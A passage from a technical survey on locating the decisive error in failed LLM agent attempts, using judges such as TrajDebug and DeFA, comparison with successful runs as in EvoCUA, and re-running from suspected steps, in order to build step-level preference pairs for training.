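Here $\tau^{(S)}$ is the trajectory with every step in the set $S$ corrected and the later steps adapted accordingly. If a perfect agent continued from the first mistake, one correction would always be enough, as long as the task was still solvable at that point. Real agents make further mistakes, so they may need more corrections. An agent's chance of success can also decline a little at each of many steps, and then no small set explains the failure. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not handle such cases well, and they test it against benchmark labels that mark a single step.

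In other failures, there may be no better action. Zhao and colleagues attribute 8.8% of the failures they studied to obstacles in the environment. A preference pair built from such an attempt has no obvious chosen action.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several valid explanations, and that language models score low largely because benchmarks accept only one. On the paper's own benchmark, which collects explanations from several experts, recent models match human judgement much better. This is only partly reassuring for preference pairs, because a developer can use any step where the agent chose badly, but a plausible explanation may point to a step where it chose well.

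### The other mistakes in a failed attempt

The decisive error is usually one mistake among many. In a pilot study by Qi and colleagues, three annotators looked for local errors in 50 failed attempts from Who&When and a benchmark of household, web-research and shopping tasks. A step counted as an error only if all three marked it independently and cited evidence. They found 381 errors in 1,373 steps, an average of 7.6 per attempt.

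Qi and colleagues call the first decisive error the critical error, and each attempt had one. Of the other 331 mistakes, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%), and another 104 (31.4%) persisted to the end. The other 22 (6.6%) were dormant, meaning the agent never repaired them but nothing later depended on them, such as a miscount of search results that the agent never used.

The first mistake in an attempt is therefore a poor guess at the cause of the failure. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful command-line attempts. Recognising repairs is not enough to identify the cause either. A judge that found every mistake and every repair in the pilot study would still have about three candidates per failure, because an average of two other errors persisted alongside the critical one. Choosing among them at random would be right about a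 third of the time.

The percentages are approximate because the annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 for whether a step contained an error and 0.38 for what happened to the error afterwards.

### Following each mistake to the end

Qi and colleagues built TrajDebug to track what became of each mistake before deciding which one caused the failure. A language model does the reading at every stage.

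In the first stage, the model compresses the history by writing three versions of each step, of up to 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. It has to copy names, numbers and constraints word for word. Later stages use the longest version for the steps under examination and a shorter one for distant steps. The judge can then check an action at step 90 against a rule from the task description without reading 90 full steps.

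Next, the model checks each step for mistakes. For each one it finds, it must quote both the wrong statement or action and the text it contradicts, which can be in the task, the earlier history or the same step. TrajDebug discards findings without both quotations. In the train booking, the model could quote the agent's choice of a train with one change and the word "direct" in the request.

In the third stage, the model groups findings that contradict the same thing and decides whether the agent later fixed the problem. It also looks for lasting damage, which can be an irreversible action, a violation still present at the end, or a repair that took more than half of the attempt. TrajDebug drops mistakes that did no lasting damage, such as the wrong date at step 2. Finally, the model compares the remaining candidates and picks the one that best explains the failure, which may not be the earliest.

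Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a customer-service agent that had to change a flight reservation and, if $200 was enough, upgrade it. The airline's rules required the same cabin class on every flight in a reservation. The attempt took 49 steps. TrajDebug found 15 contradictions in it, grouped them into nine mistakes and kept four. The earliest was a forgotten insurance fee at step 13, which distorted the cost estimates but would not have prevented a correct result. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, which the rules forbade. The other two mistakes, which began at steps 33 and 39, were failed attempts to pay for this upgrade. TrajDebug chose step 25, as did the human annotators.

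### How often judges name the annotated step

Qi and colleagues tested TrajDebug on 869 failed attempts, including 486 new ones they annotated. The judges received each attempt and the fact that it had failed, but not the right answer or the failing tests. A prediction counted only if it named the exact step annotated.

One of the rival methods, *AgentDebug*, sorts errors by the part of the agent's work in which they arise, such as memory, reflection, planning or action, and then isolates the root cause. Its developers also built a benchmark, which has 200 annotated failures according to *CatchBench* (2026), and report step accuracy 17% above the strongest baseline on it. Qi and colleagues reran AgentDebug with Qwen3-235B, the open model they used for TrajDebug. The table also includes results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average of the seven models the researchers prompted directly.

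| Failed attempts from | Average steps | TrajDebug (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct prompt (%) | AgentDebug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 8.7 | 48.4 | 46.8 | 40.5 |
| GAIA (web research) | 28.7 | 38.8 | 30.6 | 36.0 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 29.3 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 26.0 |
| Who&When, long | 51.6 | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.1 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 51.8 | 26.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 60.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
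| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 119.7 | 24.4 | 17.4 | 10.5 |
| Average of the seven | 50.0 | 34.1 | 31.3 | 23.7 |

With a direct prompt, Qwen3-235B averaged 25.7%, so TrajDebug's stages added 8.4 points. TrajDebug led Gemini by only 2.8 points, and on SWE-Bench Pro it got 21 of 86 answers right against Gemini's 15. A stronger model with a simple prompt can therefore come close to a weaker model with an elaborate procedure. AgentDebug beat the direct prompt to Qwen3-235B on all three parts of its own benchmark (GAIA, WebShop and ALFWorld) but did worse on the other four sets, which suggests that its error categories don't transfer well.

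Accuracy falls as attempts get longer. Qi and colleagues compared TrajDebug with other methods, which found the annotated step 35% to 50% of the time on the shortest attempts and less than 15% of the time on the longest. TrajDebug stayed above 20%. Much of its advantage comes from compressing the attempt's history. When Qi and colleagues cut off overlong text instead, its accuracy fell from 24.4% to 15.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 52.8% to 20.0% on τ²-Bench. Removing the stage that checks whether a mistake was resolved lowered accuracy on SWE-Bench Pro to 16.3%, slightly below that of prompting the same model directly.

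### How far people agree

Human annotators don't always choose the same step either. On τ²-Bench, the three annotators of each attempt reached a kappa of 0.91, which is close to perfect agreement. On SWE-Bench Pro, kappa was 0.67, and two annotators chose the same step in 66.7% of comparisons.

The agreement figure for software excludes the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues had 110 software attempts annotated and dropped 24 in which no two annotators chose the same step. With these included, two annotators would have agreed only about 52% of the time. Roughly a fifth of the long software failures therefore had no majority label to score a judge against.

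The annotators also saw suggestions from three language models before deciding, which may have made their answers more similar. Zhang and colleagues' three experts worked without such help. They spent about 84 hours on the 184 attempts in Who&When and marked between 15% and 30% of their first labels as uncertain. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so the final labels look more certain than the experts' first judgments were.

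This disagreement explains only part of the judges' low scores. On τ²-Bench, where people almost always agreed, the best judge still missed nearly half the labels.

### What newer judges achieve

Because Who&When has been in use since 2025, it shows how fast the judges have improved. Its short attempts have at most ten steps, and its long ones have up to 130.

| Source | Judge | Short attempts (%) | Long attempts (%) |
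|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, reading one step at a time | 15.3–25.5 | 7.0–8.8 |
| Qi and colleagues | TrajDebug | 48.4 | 22.4 |
| Rafi and colleagues | FALAT, best model for each column | 46.0 | 29.1 |

In 2025, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing on the short attempts when it read the whole record at once, scoring about 13% against 19% for guessing. On the longest records, all three of Zhang and colleagues' reading methods scored close to 0%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave a direct prompt to five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They found the annotated step 43% to 52% of the time on short attempts and 25% to 39% on long ones. The percentages imply a test set of only about 28 long attempts, so a single attempt changes the score by 3.6 points. Even so, better models alone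 have clearly raised accuracy considerably since 2025.

A judge that follows the agent's own reasoning can miss an early false assumption, because the later steps may all be consistent with it. FALAT therefore starts by writing down how the task should be solved, without reading the intermediate steps, and compares the attempt with that expectation. It then traces which steps introduced an error and which only passed it on, keeps three candidates, and checks whether correcting each one would rescue the result. Starting with a written expectation added 5.5 points on short attempts but nothing on long ones.

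*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a related problem, "downstream contamination". A later step can look worse than the original mistake because it inherits the consequences, so a judge that scores each step separately tends to pick a step after the mistake. In the train booking, the payment and the false report of success both look more alarming than the choice of train.

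*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by having a language model record which steps used which earlier results, mark suspicious steps, and trace each one back to its sources and forward to its effects. DeFA found the annotated step in 52.7% of all 184 attempts in Who&When. The best of seven other methods that Deng and colleagues ran on the same model reached 43.5%. TrajDebug and FALAT average about 40% over the same attempts, although they ran on different models.

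DeFA's list of candidate steps included the annotated step in 83.2% of attempts, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong candidate. When Deng and colleagues kept the list but withheld the explanations of how errors had spread, accuracy fell to 40.2%. In attempts of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA identified the annotated step only 17.2% of the time, but this was still more often than any of the other seven methods.

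DeFA reached 80.3% on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose developers planted the errors. Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, because fewer other mistakes surround them, and many of these attempts are short. The records can also reveal where the errors are, and *BLADE* (2026) removed data that did so from the same benchmark. The 80.3% is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will do on an agent's own failures.

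A model's internal activations may also contain more information about an error than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues recorded the activations of small open models as they read each attempt, then trained a simple linear classifier to pick out the annotated step. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right on 47.6% of short attempts and 28.6% of long ones, while the model's own answers reached at most 14.3% and 7.1%. The classifier was trained on annotated examples and the prompted model was not, so the comparison overstates how much information about the error the model had already encoded. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that raw activations separate root causes from other steps only to a limited degree, and trained an additional encoder to sharpen the difference.

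### What this accuracy means for preference pairs

Suppose a developer takes 1,000 failed attempts and builds one pair from each at the step the judge names. With TrajDebug's average accuracy, about 340 pairs would reject the annotated step and 660 would reject a different one. On long software attempts, about 240 would reject the annotated step. Even at DeFA's 52.7%, nearly half of the pairs would reject a different step.

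Some of those pairs are still useful. In the train booking, a pair at step 2 would teach the agent to enter the right date, which is correct even though it would not have saved the booking. A pair at step 7 could teach the agent to check a ticket before paying. But a pair at step 3 would penalise the agent for correcting its own mistake.

The benchmarks score these misses alike, so the share that still land on a real mistake is unknown. The pilot study allows a rough estimate. Apart from the critical errors, a quarter of the steps in its attempts were mistakes. If TrajDebug's misses fell on random steps, the rejected step would be a real mistake in about half of its pairs, counting the pairs where it found the annotated step. The true share is probably higher, because judges look for steps that seem wrong.

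A preference pair concerns a single decision, so a judge needs to find the exact step, not just a nearby one. Closeness scores can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. On Who&When, DeFA came within three steps of the label in 71.7% of attempts, but on a ten-step attempt that range can cover seven steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a direct prompt scored about the same (72.8%) but named the exact step only 14.7% of the time. On the long attempts, FALAT's best model for exact accuracy was within three steps in 40.0% of cases and within five in 49.1%, so about half of its choices were more than five steps away.

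The effect of wrong pairs also depends on whether the judge's misses follow a pattern. If they scatter over many kinds of sound action, training penalises each kind only occasionally. If the judge regularly picks a late consequence of a mistake rather than the mistake itself, training would keep penalising the same reasonable responses to a bad situation. A judge's errors therefore do more harm here than in Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, where a harmful step that the critic missed only stayed in the imitation data.

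Developers can often give a judge more information than these benchmarks do, since they have the outcome check and sometimes the correct answer. The three models that suggested labels in Qi and colleagues' study were given the correct task specification and the details of the failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's suggestions matched the final labels in 76.8% of the τ²-Bench attempts, compared with 52.5% when it had only the failed attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's match rate rose from 10.5% to 55.8%. Some of this increase may be because the annotators had read the suggestions and were influenced by them. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier test, the correct answer raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on short attempts from 15.3% to 25.5%, but it didn't help on long ones.

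A diagnosis can be useful as advice even when it names the wrong step. Qi and colleagues gave an agent written feedback on its failed attempts and let it try those tasks again. Over three sets of tasks, average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with feedback from TrajDebug and to 87.3% with feedback from a simple prompt. The comparison did not include a second attempt without feedback, and retrying alone would have solved some of the failed tasks. The result also does not carry over directly to training, because an agent can ignore poor advice in its prompt, while a training loss applies to every pair in the dataset. A developer who wants firmer evidence can re-run the attempt from the suspected step with a correction. In *DoVer* (2025), this method confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes.

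## Finding the error by comparison with a successful attempt

Agents are inconsistent, so a developer who runs the same task several times often gets both a failure and a success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, at least once in ten tries, but only about 36% in all ten. The agent therefore both succeeded and failed on roughly 42% of the tasks. If it reached the same situation in a failed and a successful attempt but then acted differently, the difference is a candidate for the decisive error, and the successful attempt contains a better action for the preference pair.

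### How EvoCUA locates the error

Xue and colleagues use such comparisons to train their computer-use agent, EvoCUA. A language model writes practice tasks and programs to check them, then runs each program on a virtual computer and revises it until it works. The agent attempts tens of thousands of these tasks on a system that can run more than 100,000 virtual computers at once. The researchers train the agent on its own successes and failures, then repeat these training stages with the improved model. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 56.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified.

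To learn from a failure, Xue and colleagues retrieve a success on the same task or on one with an equivalent meaning. They look for the first step at which the two actions differ although the environment is in a functionally equivalent state. If $m(t)$ is the step of the successful attempt that matches step $t$ of the failed one, their definition amounts to

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : s^-_t \simeq s^+_{m(t)} \ \text{ and } \ a^-_t \neq a^+_{m(t)}\,\}$$

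The minus sign marks the failed attempt and the plus sign the successful one. The symbol $\simeq$ means that the states are the same for the purposes of the task, even if the clock on the screen differs. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compare the two attempts and list the steps of the failed one that look like errors.
2. For each suspected step $t$, take the failed attempt's screenshot and action.
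3. Go through steps $t-w$ to $t+w$ of the successful attempt, and ask a vision-language model whether the action there fits the failed attempt's situation.
4. If one fits, convert its screen coordinates to the failed attempt's screenshot, where the button may be in a different place.
5. Have the model write reasoning for this action, and store it as chosen and the failed attempt's action as rejected. A second pair, for the step after the error, teaches the agent to recover.

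The algorithm is looser than the definition. It can return several steps per failure, and it relies on an error analysis in stage 1, so which differences count still depends on a model's judgement. In stage 3, the vision-language model receives the failed attempt's screenshot and both actions, but not the successful attempt's screenshot, so it tests whether the successful action would make sense on the failed attempt's screen. This is a weaker condition than requiring the two states to match.

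The window $w$ also limits which matches the algorithm can find. In the train booking, the wrong date and its correction put the failed attempt one step behind a clean one, so a window of one step would be enough. After a 20-step detour, the matching moment could lie outside the window, and the algorithm would skip the suspected step. Xue and colleagues describe a fallback in which a general model writes a new action when nothing in the successful attempt fits.

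### First and last divergence

Suppose a second attempt at the train booking succeeded in seven steps. The agent opened the site, entered the right date, sorted by price, chose the cheapest direct train, filled in the details, paid and reported success. The two attempts first diverge at step 2, where both agents had the same empty form but the failed one typed the wrong date. But the failed attempt corrected the date at step 3. The definition above doesn't exclude repaired mistakes, so the error analysis has to exclude them.

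Comparing the two attempts backwards from the end gives a different answer. Both paid on the payment page and filled in the same details before that, so the last difference between them is the choice of train at step 5, which is the first decisive error. This comparison skips the wrong date because the attempts match again after the date is corrected.

The last divergence can also be too late. Suppose the successful agent had picked the same train with a change, noticed the change on the payment page, and clicked a link to choose another journey. The last divergence would then be the payment at step 7. A preference pair at that step would teach the agent to check before paying, but it would leave the bad choice at step 5 uncorrected, because comparing two attempts can't reveal a mistake they both made.

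Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, search from late to early when training web agents at Microsoft. A language model first assigns each failure one of eleven types, such as a filter that the agent never applied or a booking that it never completed. The program then takes pairs of steps, one from each attempt, and scores them:

$$S = 0.50\,S_{\text{state}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{action}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{type}}$$

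The state score compares the page address, the visible page elements, the agent's notes and how far along each attempt is. The action score is higher when the two actions differ in a way that matters, such as a click on a different kind of control. The type score checks whether the steps around the failed action show the assigned type of failure while those around the successful one avoid it. Liu and colleagues require a state score of at least 0.60 and a total of at least 0.62, and they drop differences that consist only of searching, or only of waiting, scrolling and going back. The program keeps the highest-scoring pair, which need not be the latest, although they describe the result as the last critical divergence.

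At each of about 4,500 selected states, the model proposes eight actions, and reinforcement learning rewards each one by how closely it matches the action from the successful attempt. The failed action helps to find the state but isn't used in training. Before this training, the models on average gave the wrong action a higher probability than the right one at these states, so the search had found real weaknesses.

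Training on the selected states raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.4% to 66.4% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Reinforcement learning on all steps reached only 60.8%. The selected states also did better on two other benchmarks, by 2.0 and 4.8 points, so concentrating on divergences evidently helped. Liu and colleagues did not test training on the first divergence or on an equal number of random states, so it is unknown how much the backward search contributed.

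Exact records make it much simpler to align a failed attempt with a successful one. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten simulated websites that log the agent's position and the information it has seen. They define the split as the last state that both attempts visited. When neither attempt finished there, most of the six agents usually went wrong by opening the wrong item's page. In other failures, the agent finished too early, or kept browsing from a state where the successful attempt had finished.

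In Verma's handbook, a checking program labels every step of every attempt as passing or failing, with no search for a first or last divergence. The handbook's code then groups steps that share the page address, the goal and a hash of the page structure (a short string that changes whenever the structure does). Within each group, it pairs every passing action with every failing one, so four passing and three failing steps give twelve pairs. For the train booking, this could produce pairs at the date form, the list of trains and the payment page. Neither attempt has to succeed as a whole, but the pairs are only as reliable as the checking program's labels.

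### Valid routes that merely differ

Two attempts can differ without either being wrong. One agent might sort the trains by price while another filters for direct ones, and both can find the right ticket. If the first agent later fails for some other reason, someone comparing the attempts may mistake the sorting for the error.

Even successful attempts at the same task differ a great deal. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an agent try 300 software issues five times each. On the 37 issues it solved every time, the average similarity between two attempts' sequences of actions was 0.61, where 1 means identical. The attempts changed nearly the same set of files but reached them through different actions.

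Li, Yu and colleagues then compared a successful attempt with a failed one on each of 43 issues that had both. A language model that was shown the outcomes identified a meaningful divergence in 40 of them. It then judged the two actions at each divergence, once in each order, without seeing the outcomes or anything that happened afterwards. It rated both actions reasonable in at least one order in 31 cases, and consistently accepted just one action in only two. A second model rated both actions reasonable in 26 cases, 20 of which were among the first model's 31.

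Many of these divergences may have mattered, since an action can look reasonable and still be the worse choice, but a developer cannot tell which ones did from the difference alone. The two models also named the same pair of steps in fewer than half of the cases where both found a divergence, although their choices were usually close. A successful reference therefore narrows the search without identifying the exact step.

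Harmless differences between attempts produce contradictory preference pairs. Suppose two actions each lead to success with probability $p$. If each is tried once, the outcomes differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is one half when $p = 0.5$. Each action is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, so across many attempts the same action is chosen about as often as it is rejected. Counting how often each action succeeds from the same state reveals this if there are enough attempts. Running the comparison on two successful attempts is another check. Any divergence it finds there cannot have caused a failure, so the number of these divergences estimates its false alarms.

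Some environments record which actions were correct, so preference pairs can be checked directly. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) built pairs for customer-service agents on τ²-Bench and used these records to filter them. The filter removed a pair if the successful attempt had made an error before the divergence, or if the benchmark marked the rejected action as correct. It removed 12% of the candidate pairs for banking, 14% for telecom, 26% for airlines and 57% for retail.

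Methods that also judge the rest of the failed attempt depend even more on the divergence being a real error. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) finds the divergence by comparing screens, then grades how bad the failure was by estimating the number of wrong steps after it. If the divergence was only the start of a valid alternative route, the method may count sound steps on that route as errors.

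Liu and colleagues drop the failed action, which avoids penalising it directly. But the model still earns a low reward when it proposes a different action that would also work, because that action doesn't match the recorded one. They acknowledge that their method can't credit valid strategies that depart from the successful attempt.

### Similar screens with different histories

How strictly to match states is a trade-off. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) groups identical states across attempts at one task and compares the actions taken from them, to credit each step separately in reinforcement learning. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that 30% to 36% of steps had no matching step under exact matching. For search agents, whose observations are long texts, *KnowGPO* (2026) reports that only 51.8%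 of steps had a match. Matching by what the agent had learned so far raised the share to 97.8%. To form a preference pair, the matched steps must also take different actions, and there must be a reason to prefer one of them.

Looser matching finds more steps to compare but can treat different situations as the same. For example, two lists of trains may look alike even though one agent set the wrong date several screens earlier. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on ALFWorld and WebShop. It estimated each action's advantage from steps with the same current state, then from steps that also had the same recent history. The first estimates were noticeably biased, but few steps matched in both respects.

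Their remedy uses several groups at once. Group $k$ contains the steps that share the current state and the $k$ states before it. If $A_k$ is the advantage estimated within that group, the final estimate is

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k A_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}(j+1)^\alpha}$$

where $K$ is the longest history considered. With $\alpha$ above 0, groups with more shared history count more, and the looser groups still contribute where close matches are scarce. A developer building preference pairs could apply the same idea by ranking candidate matches by how many previous states they share.

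The harm from a false match depends on which attempt's history the pair uses. Tang treats two states as compatible if they concern the same customer record and kind of goal, and if at least 40% of the known information overlaps. A state where the failed agent looks up a reservation can therefore match one where the successful agent has already read it. Tang's state-matched pairs use the successful attempt's history, where the lookup is redundant, so rejecting it is correct but doesn't address the failure. EvoCUA's pairs use the failed attempt's history, where the lookup was necessary, so the same false match would teach the agent not to look things up.

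This fault also makes the same action on the same page preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. The contradiction disappears once the developer groups the pairs by earlier steps, whereas a contradiction caused by equally good routes remains. The developer can check more directly with logs of the environment's hidden state, such as the selected date or the contents of a file.

### Tasks with no success to compare with

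This comparison requires a successful attempt at the same issue, so it can't be used on the issues the agent always fails, where it needs the most help. Of Li, Yu and colleagues' 300 issues, 212 had no success in five attempts, and only 51 had both successful and failed attempts. Their counts imply that only 148 of the 1,208 failed attempts (12%) could be compared with a successful attempt at the same issue. Adding attempts helps less each time. The second attempt raised the expected number of issues with at least one success by 13.1, but the fifth raised it by only 3.4.

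This method produces no pairs for tasks that the agent always fails, since it needs a successful attempt for comparison. The fault is easy to overlook because it removes pairs instead of producing bad ones. Tang discards failed attempts at tasks with no successful attempt, and ended up with 161 pairs from a benchmark of 375 tasks. Counting pairs by the task's success rate shows which tasks are missing.

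Xue and colleagues allow the successful attempt to come from an equivalent task. This lets more failed attempts be compared with a success, but the tasks must match closely. A booking for the cheapest train of any kind would be a bad reference for a request that says "direct", because it could make the wrong choice at step 5 look right. A chosen action that conflicts with the original request is a sign that the tasks don't match closely enough, so a judge should check each borrowed action against that request.

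Comparison with a good reference can still miss some failures. In Tang's telecom tasks, about half of the attempts used up their 50 steps looking up information and never made the change the customer wanted. Tang notes that preference pairs built where attempts diverge give no direct signal for these failures, and suggests demonstrations of when to stop gathering information.

### Environments that behave differently each time

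A successful attempt and a failed one may also differ because of the environment. Xue and colleagues report that delays, network problems and small changes in how the screen is drawn can make the same sequence of actions lead to different states. A click that works in one attempt may fail in another because the page hasn't loaded yet. Someone comparing the two would then identify the next action that differs as the error, though it may be a sensible response to the failed click.

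Removing randomness from the model is not enough to make an agent's runs repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set three agents to choose their most probable output every time and removed variation caused by processing several requests together. One of the agents, OpenCUA, succeeded in 25.9% of single runs but solved 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. If its runs were fully repeatable, the two figures would be equal. Cosmetic changes to the screen also reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time, from 61.2% to 55.7%, so an agent may act differently in states that are equivalent for the task.

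Different observations after the same action from matched states are a sign that the environment is unstable. A developer can check for this by replaying the successful attempt's actions several times and dropping the task if they don't pass every time. When Xue and colleagues restore a computer to an earlier point to collect corrections, they keep only cases where the restored state matches the original record. A pair built by comparing two old attempts needs the same check, because a difference in the environment just before the attempts diverge would otherwise look like a difference between the actions.

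## Testing a suspected step by re-running from it

A developer who can restore an environment to an earlier point can test a suspected step directly. They put the agent back in the situation before the step, carry out a different action, and let the agent finish. If the agent now succeeds much more often than it does after its original action, the original action was a mistake. The test also works on tasks the agent has never solved, where there is no successful attempt to compare with. Its drawbacks are that it requires extra runs and that a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

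### Estimating the value of an action

The most thorough version re-runs from every step. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, call their method IPR. After an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, a fixed copy of the agent continues to the end $N$ times, and the average reward estimates the value of the action:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i)$$

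Here $\tau_i$ is the attempt produced by the $i$-th continuation, and $R(\tau_i)$ is its reward, between 0 and 1. This average over random samples is called a Monte Carlo estimate. Xiong and colleagues set $N$ to 5 and generated the continuations with the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning.

IPR tests for mistakes along an expert's successful attempt. The student receives the expert's first $t-1$ steps and chooses step $t$ itself. Xiong and colleagues then estimate the value of the student's action and of the expert's. They treat the student's action as a mistake if its value is lower by more than a set margin and the student's own attempt ended with a lower reward. The margin was 0.5 on ALFWorld, which gives only a pass or fail, and 0.01 on WebShop, which gives partial marks. Since every tested state comes from an expert's attempt, IPR can't find mistakes that the student makes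 only after leaving the expert's path.

Suppose the agent booking the train is somewhat better than before. From the list of trains at step 5, it ends up with the right ticket 40% of the time. It succeeds 5% of the time after picking the train with a change, and 60% after picking the direct train. If it always picks one of these two trains, it must pick the direct one about 64% of the time. Picking the train with a change was then an occasional slip, but it was still a serious mistake, because it lowered the agent's chance of success by 55 percentage points compared with the right choice.

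Five re-runs measure such rates poorly. The standard error of a success rate $p$ estimated from $N$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{5}} \approx 0.22$$

so an estimate of the 40% rate is typically off by about 22 points. In about 8% of cases, all five runs would fail. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 96 runs.

Even so, five runs per action are enough to rank two very different actions. With true rates of 60% and 5%, the right choice of train would have more successes in 97% of comparisons. But if two actions are equally good, each leading to success 40% of the time, the expert's will still have more successes in 37% of comparisons. Requiring a margin of 0.5, which means at least three more successes out of five, cuts these false alarms to 5%, but it also misses the difference between the two trains in 40% of comparisons.

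Xiong and colleagues checked their estimates on WebShop against a hand-made score, which rates each page by how close its best product comes to the request. The estimates and the score ranked the two actions in the same order in up to 82% of pairs. They ran this check with a margin of 0.35, much wider than the 0.01 they used to build the training pairs, so the training pairs were probably less accurate. Agreement was highest when the model doing the continuations was good at the task.

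They say this takes about three times as long as training with ETO, which pairs whole attempts, but the hours they report, 5.3 against 2.5, imply about twice as long. WebShop attempts are short, however, and the number of extra steps grows quickly with length. Re-running five times after every step of a 10-step attempt takes about as many steps as 22 full attempts. For a 64-step software run, it takes about as many as 158 full attempts.

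Training a model to predict the estimates can save runs. Xiong and colleagues trained one on 70,000 actions and used it in place of the re-runs. The agent's average reward on WebShop was then 68.9, compared with 71.3 with real re-runs and 67.4 without any step values.

Another way is to spend the runs unevenly. Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, build a tree of alternative actions and repeatedly extend the branch with the highest value of

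$$V(s) + \sqrt{\frac{\eta \ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where $V(s)$ is the average reward of the runs through state $s$ so far, $N(s)$ is their number, $N(p)$ is the number through the state before it, and $\eta$ sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. From the finished tree, they take the best attempt and pair each of its actions with the lowest-valued alternative at the same point. The search soon abandons branches that start badly, so the estimate for a rejected action may come from a single unlucky run.

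### Re-running only from suspected steps

Critical step optimization (CSO), the method of Li and colleagues, uses a judge to decide where re-runs are worth the cost. The procedure starts from the agent's own failures:

1. Run the agent on the training tasks and keep the failed attempts.
2. At each step of a failed attempt, have a teacher propose five alternative actions.
3. Have a judge score the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. Keep the step as a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
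4. For each alternative above 0.65, return to the state before the step, carry out the alternative, and let the agent being trained continue to the end.
5. If this new attempt passes the outcome check, store the alternative as chosen and the original action as rejected.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both teacher and judge, and the agent was an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web, reads files and writes code. The teacher supplies only one action per re-run, because if it also finished the attempt, a success could come from its later actions, and the pair might teach the agent to enter a situation it can't handle. *ToolAnchor* (2026) also replaces a single decision, carries it out, and lets the student continue from the result.

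Li and colleagues tested the scoring and the re-running separately on 103 research questions from the GAIA benchmark. Before this training, the agent answered 35.9% of them correctly.

| How they selected the pairs | Pairs | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, then re-running | 671 | 49.5 |
| Re-running without scoring | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Scoring without re-running | 4,126 | 43.6 |

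Re-running led to about six more correct answers, even though it left only a sixth as many preference pairs. With only 103 questions, part of that gain could be chance. Scoring reduced the number of alternatives to re-run and changed accuracy by only one point, or about one question. But it missed most of the useful alternatives, since re-running without scoring found nearly three times as many that led to success.

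If the 671 pairs are what remained of the 4,126 after re-running, about 84% of the alternatives the judge approved ended in failure. Many of them may still have been good actions, because CSO re-runs each alternative only once and the agent often makes another mistake later. In the train booking, the direct train would be rejected after a single re-run 40% of the time for this reason.

The results don't depend much on the exact cut-offs. With cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.60, the trained agent answered 48.5% of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues report that this setting produced slightly fewer candidates, even though both changes loosen the rule and should admit more. Raising the number of alternatives from three to five improved accuracy from 46.6% to 49.6%, and using seven didn't improve it further.

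Li and colleagues estimate that building the pairs took about 168 million tokens per round, on top of the agent's own attempts. Scoring every step without re-running took about 141 million, so re-running added about 27 million tokens, or 19%. Sampling whole expert attempts for ETO took about 212 million. The breakdown includes scoring and re-running but not the teacher's five proposals per step, so the true total may be higher. The attempts were also short, averaging 1,381 tokens. In software runs of over 100,000 tokens, re-running would use far more tokens per candidate, and the developer would have to wait for each run to finish.

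### CausalFlow and the smallest repair

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test the steps of a failed attempt without scoring them first. A language model proposes three corrected versions of each step, and the step's causal responsibility score is

$$\text{CRS}(t) = \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} R(\tau^{(t,k)})$$

where $\tau^{(t,k)}$ is the attempt with the $k$-th correction at step $t$ and new versions of all later steps. The score is 1 if any of the three corrections leads to success and 0 otherwise.

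If several corrections work, Bonagiri and colleagues keep the one that changes the least text. Their measure of similarity is

$$\frac{m}{L}\left(1 - \frac{d}{2L}\right)$$

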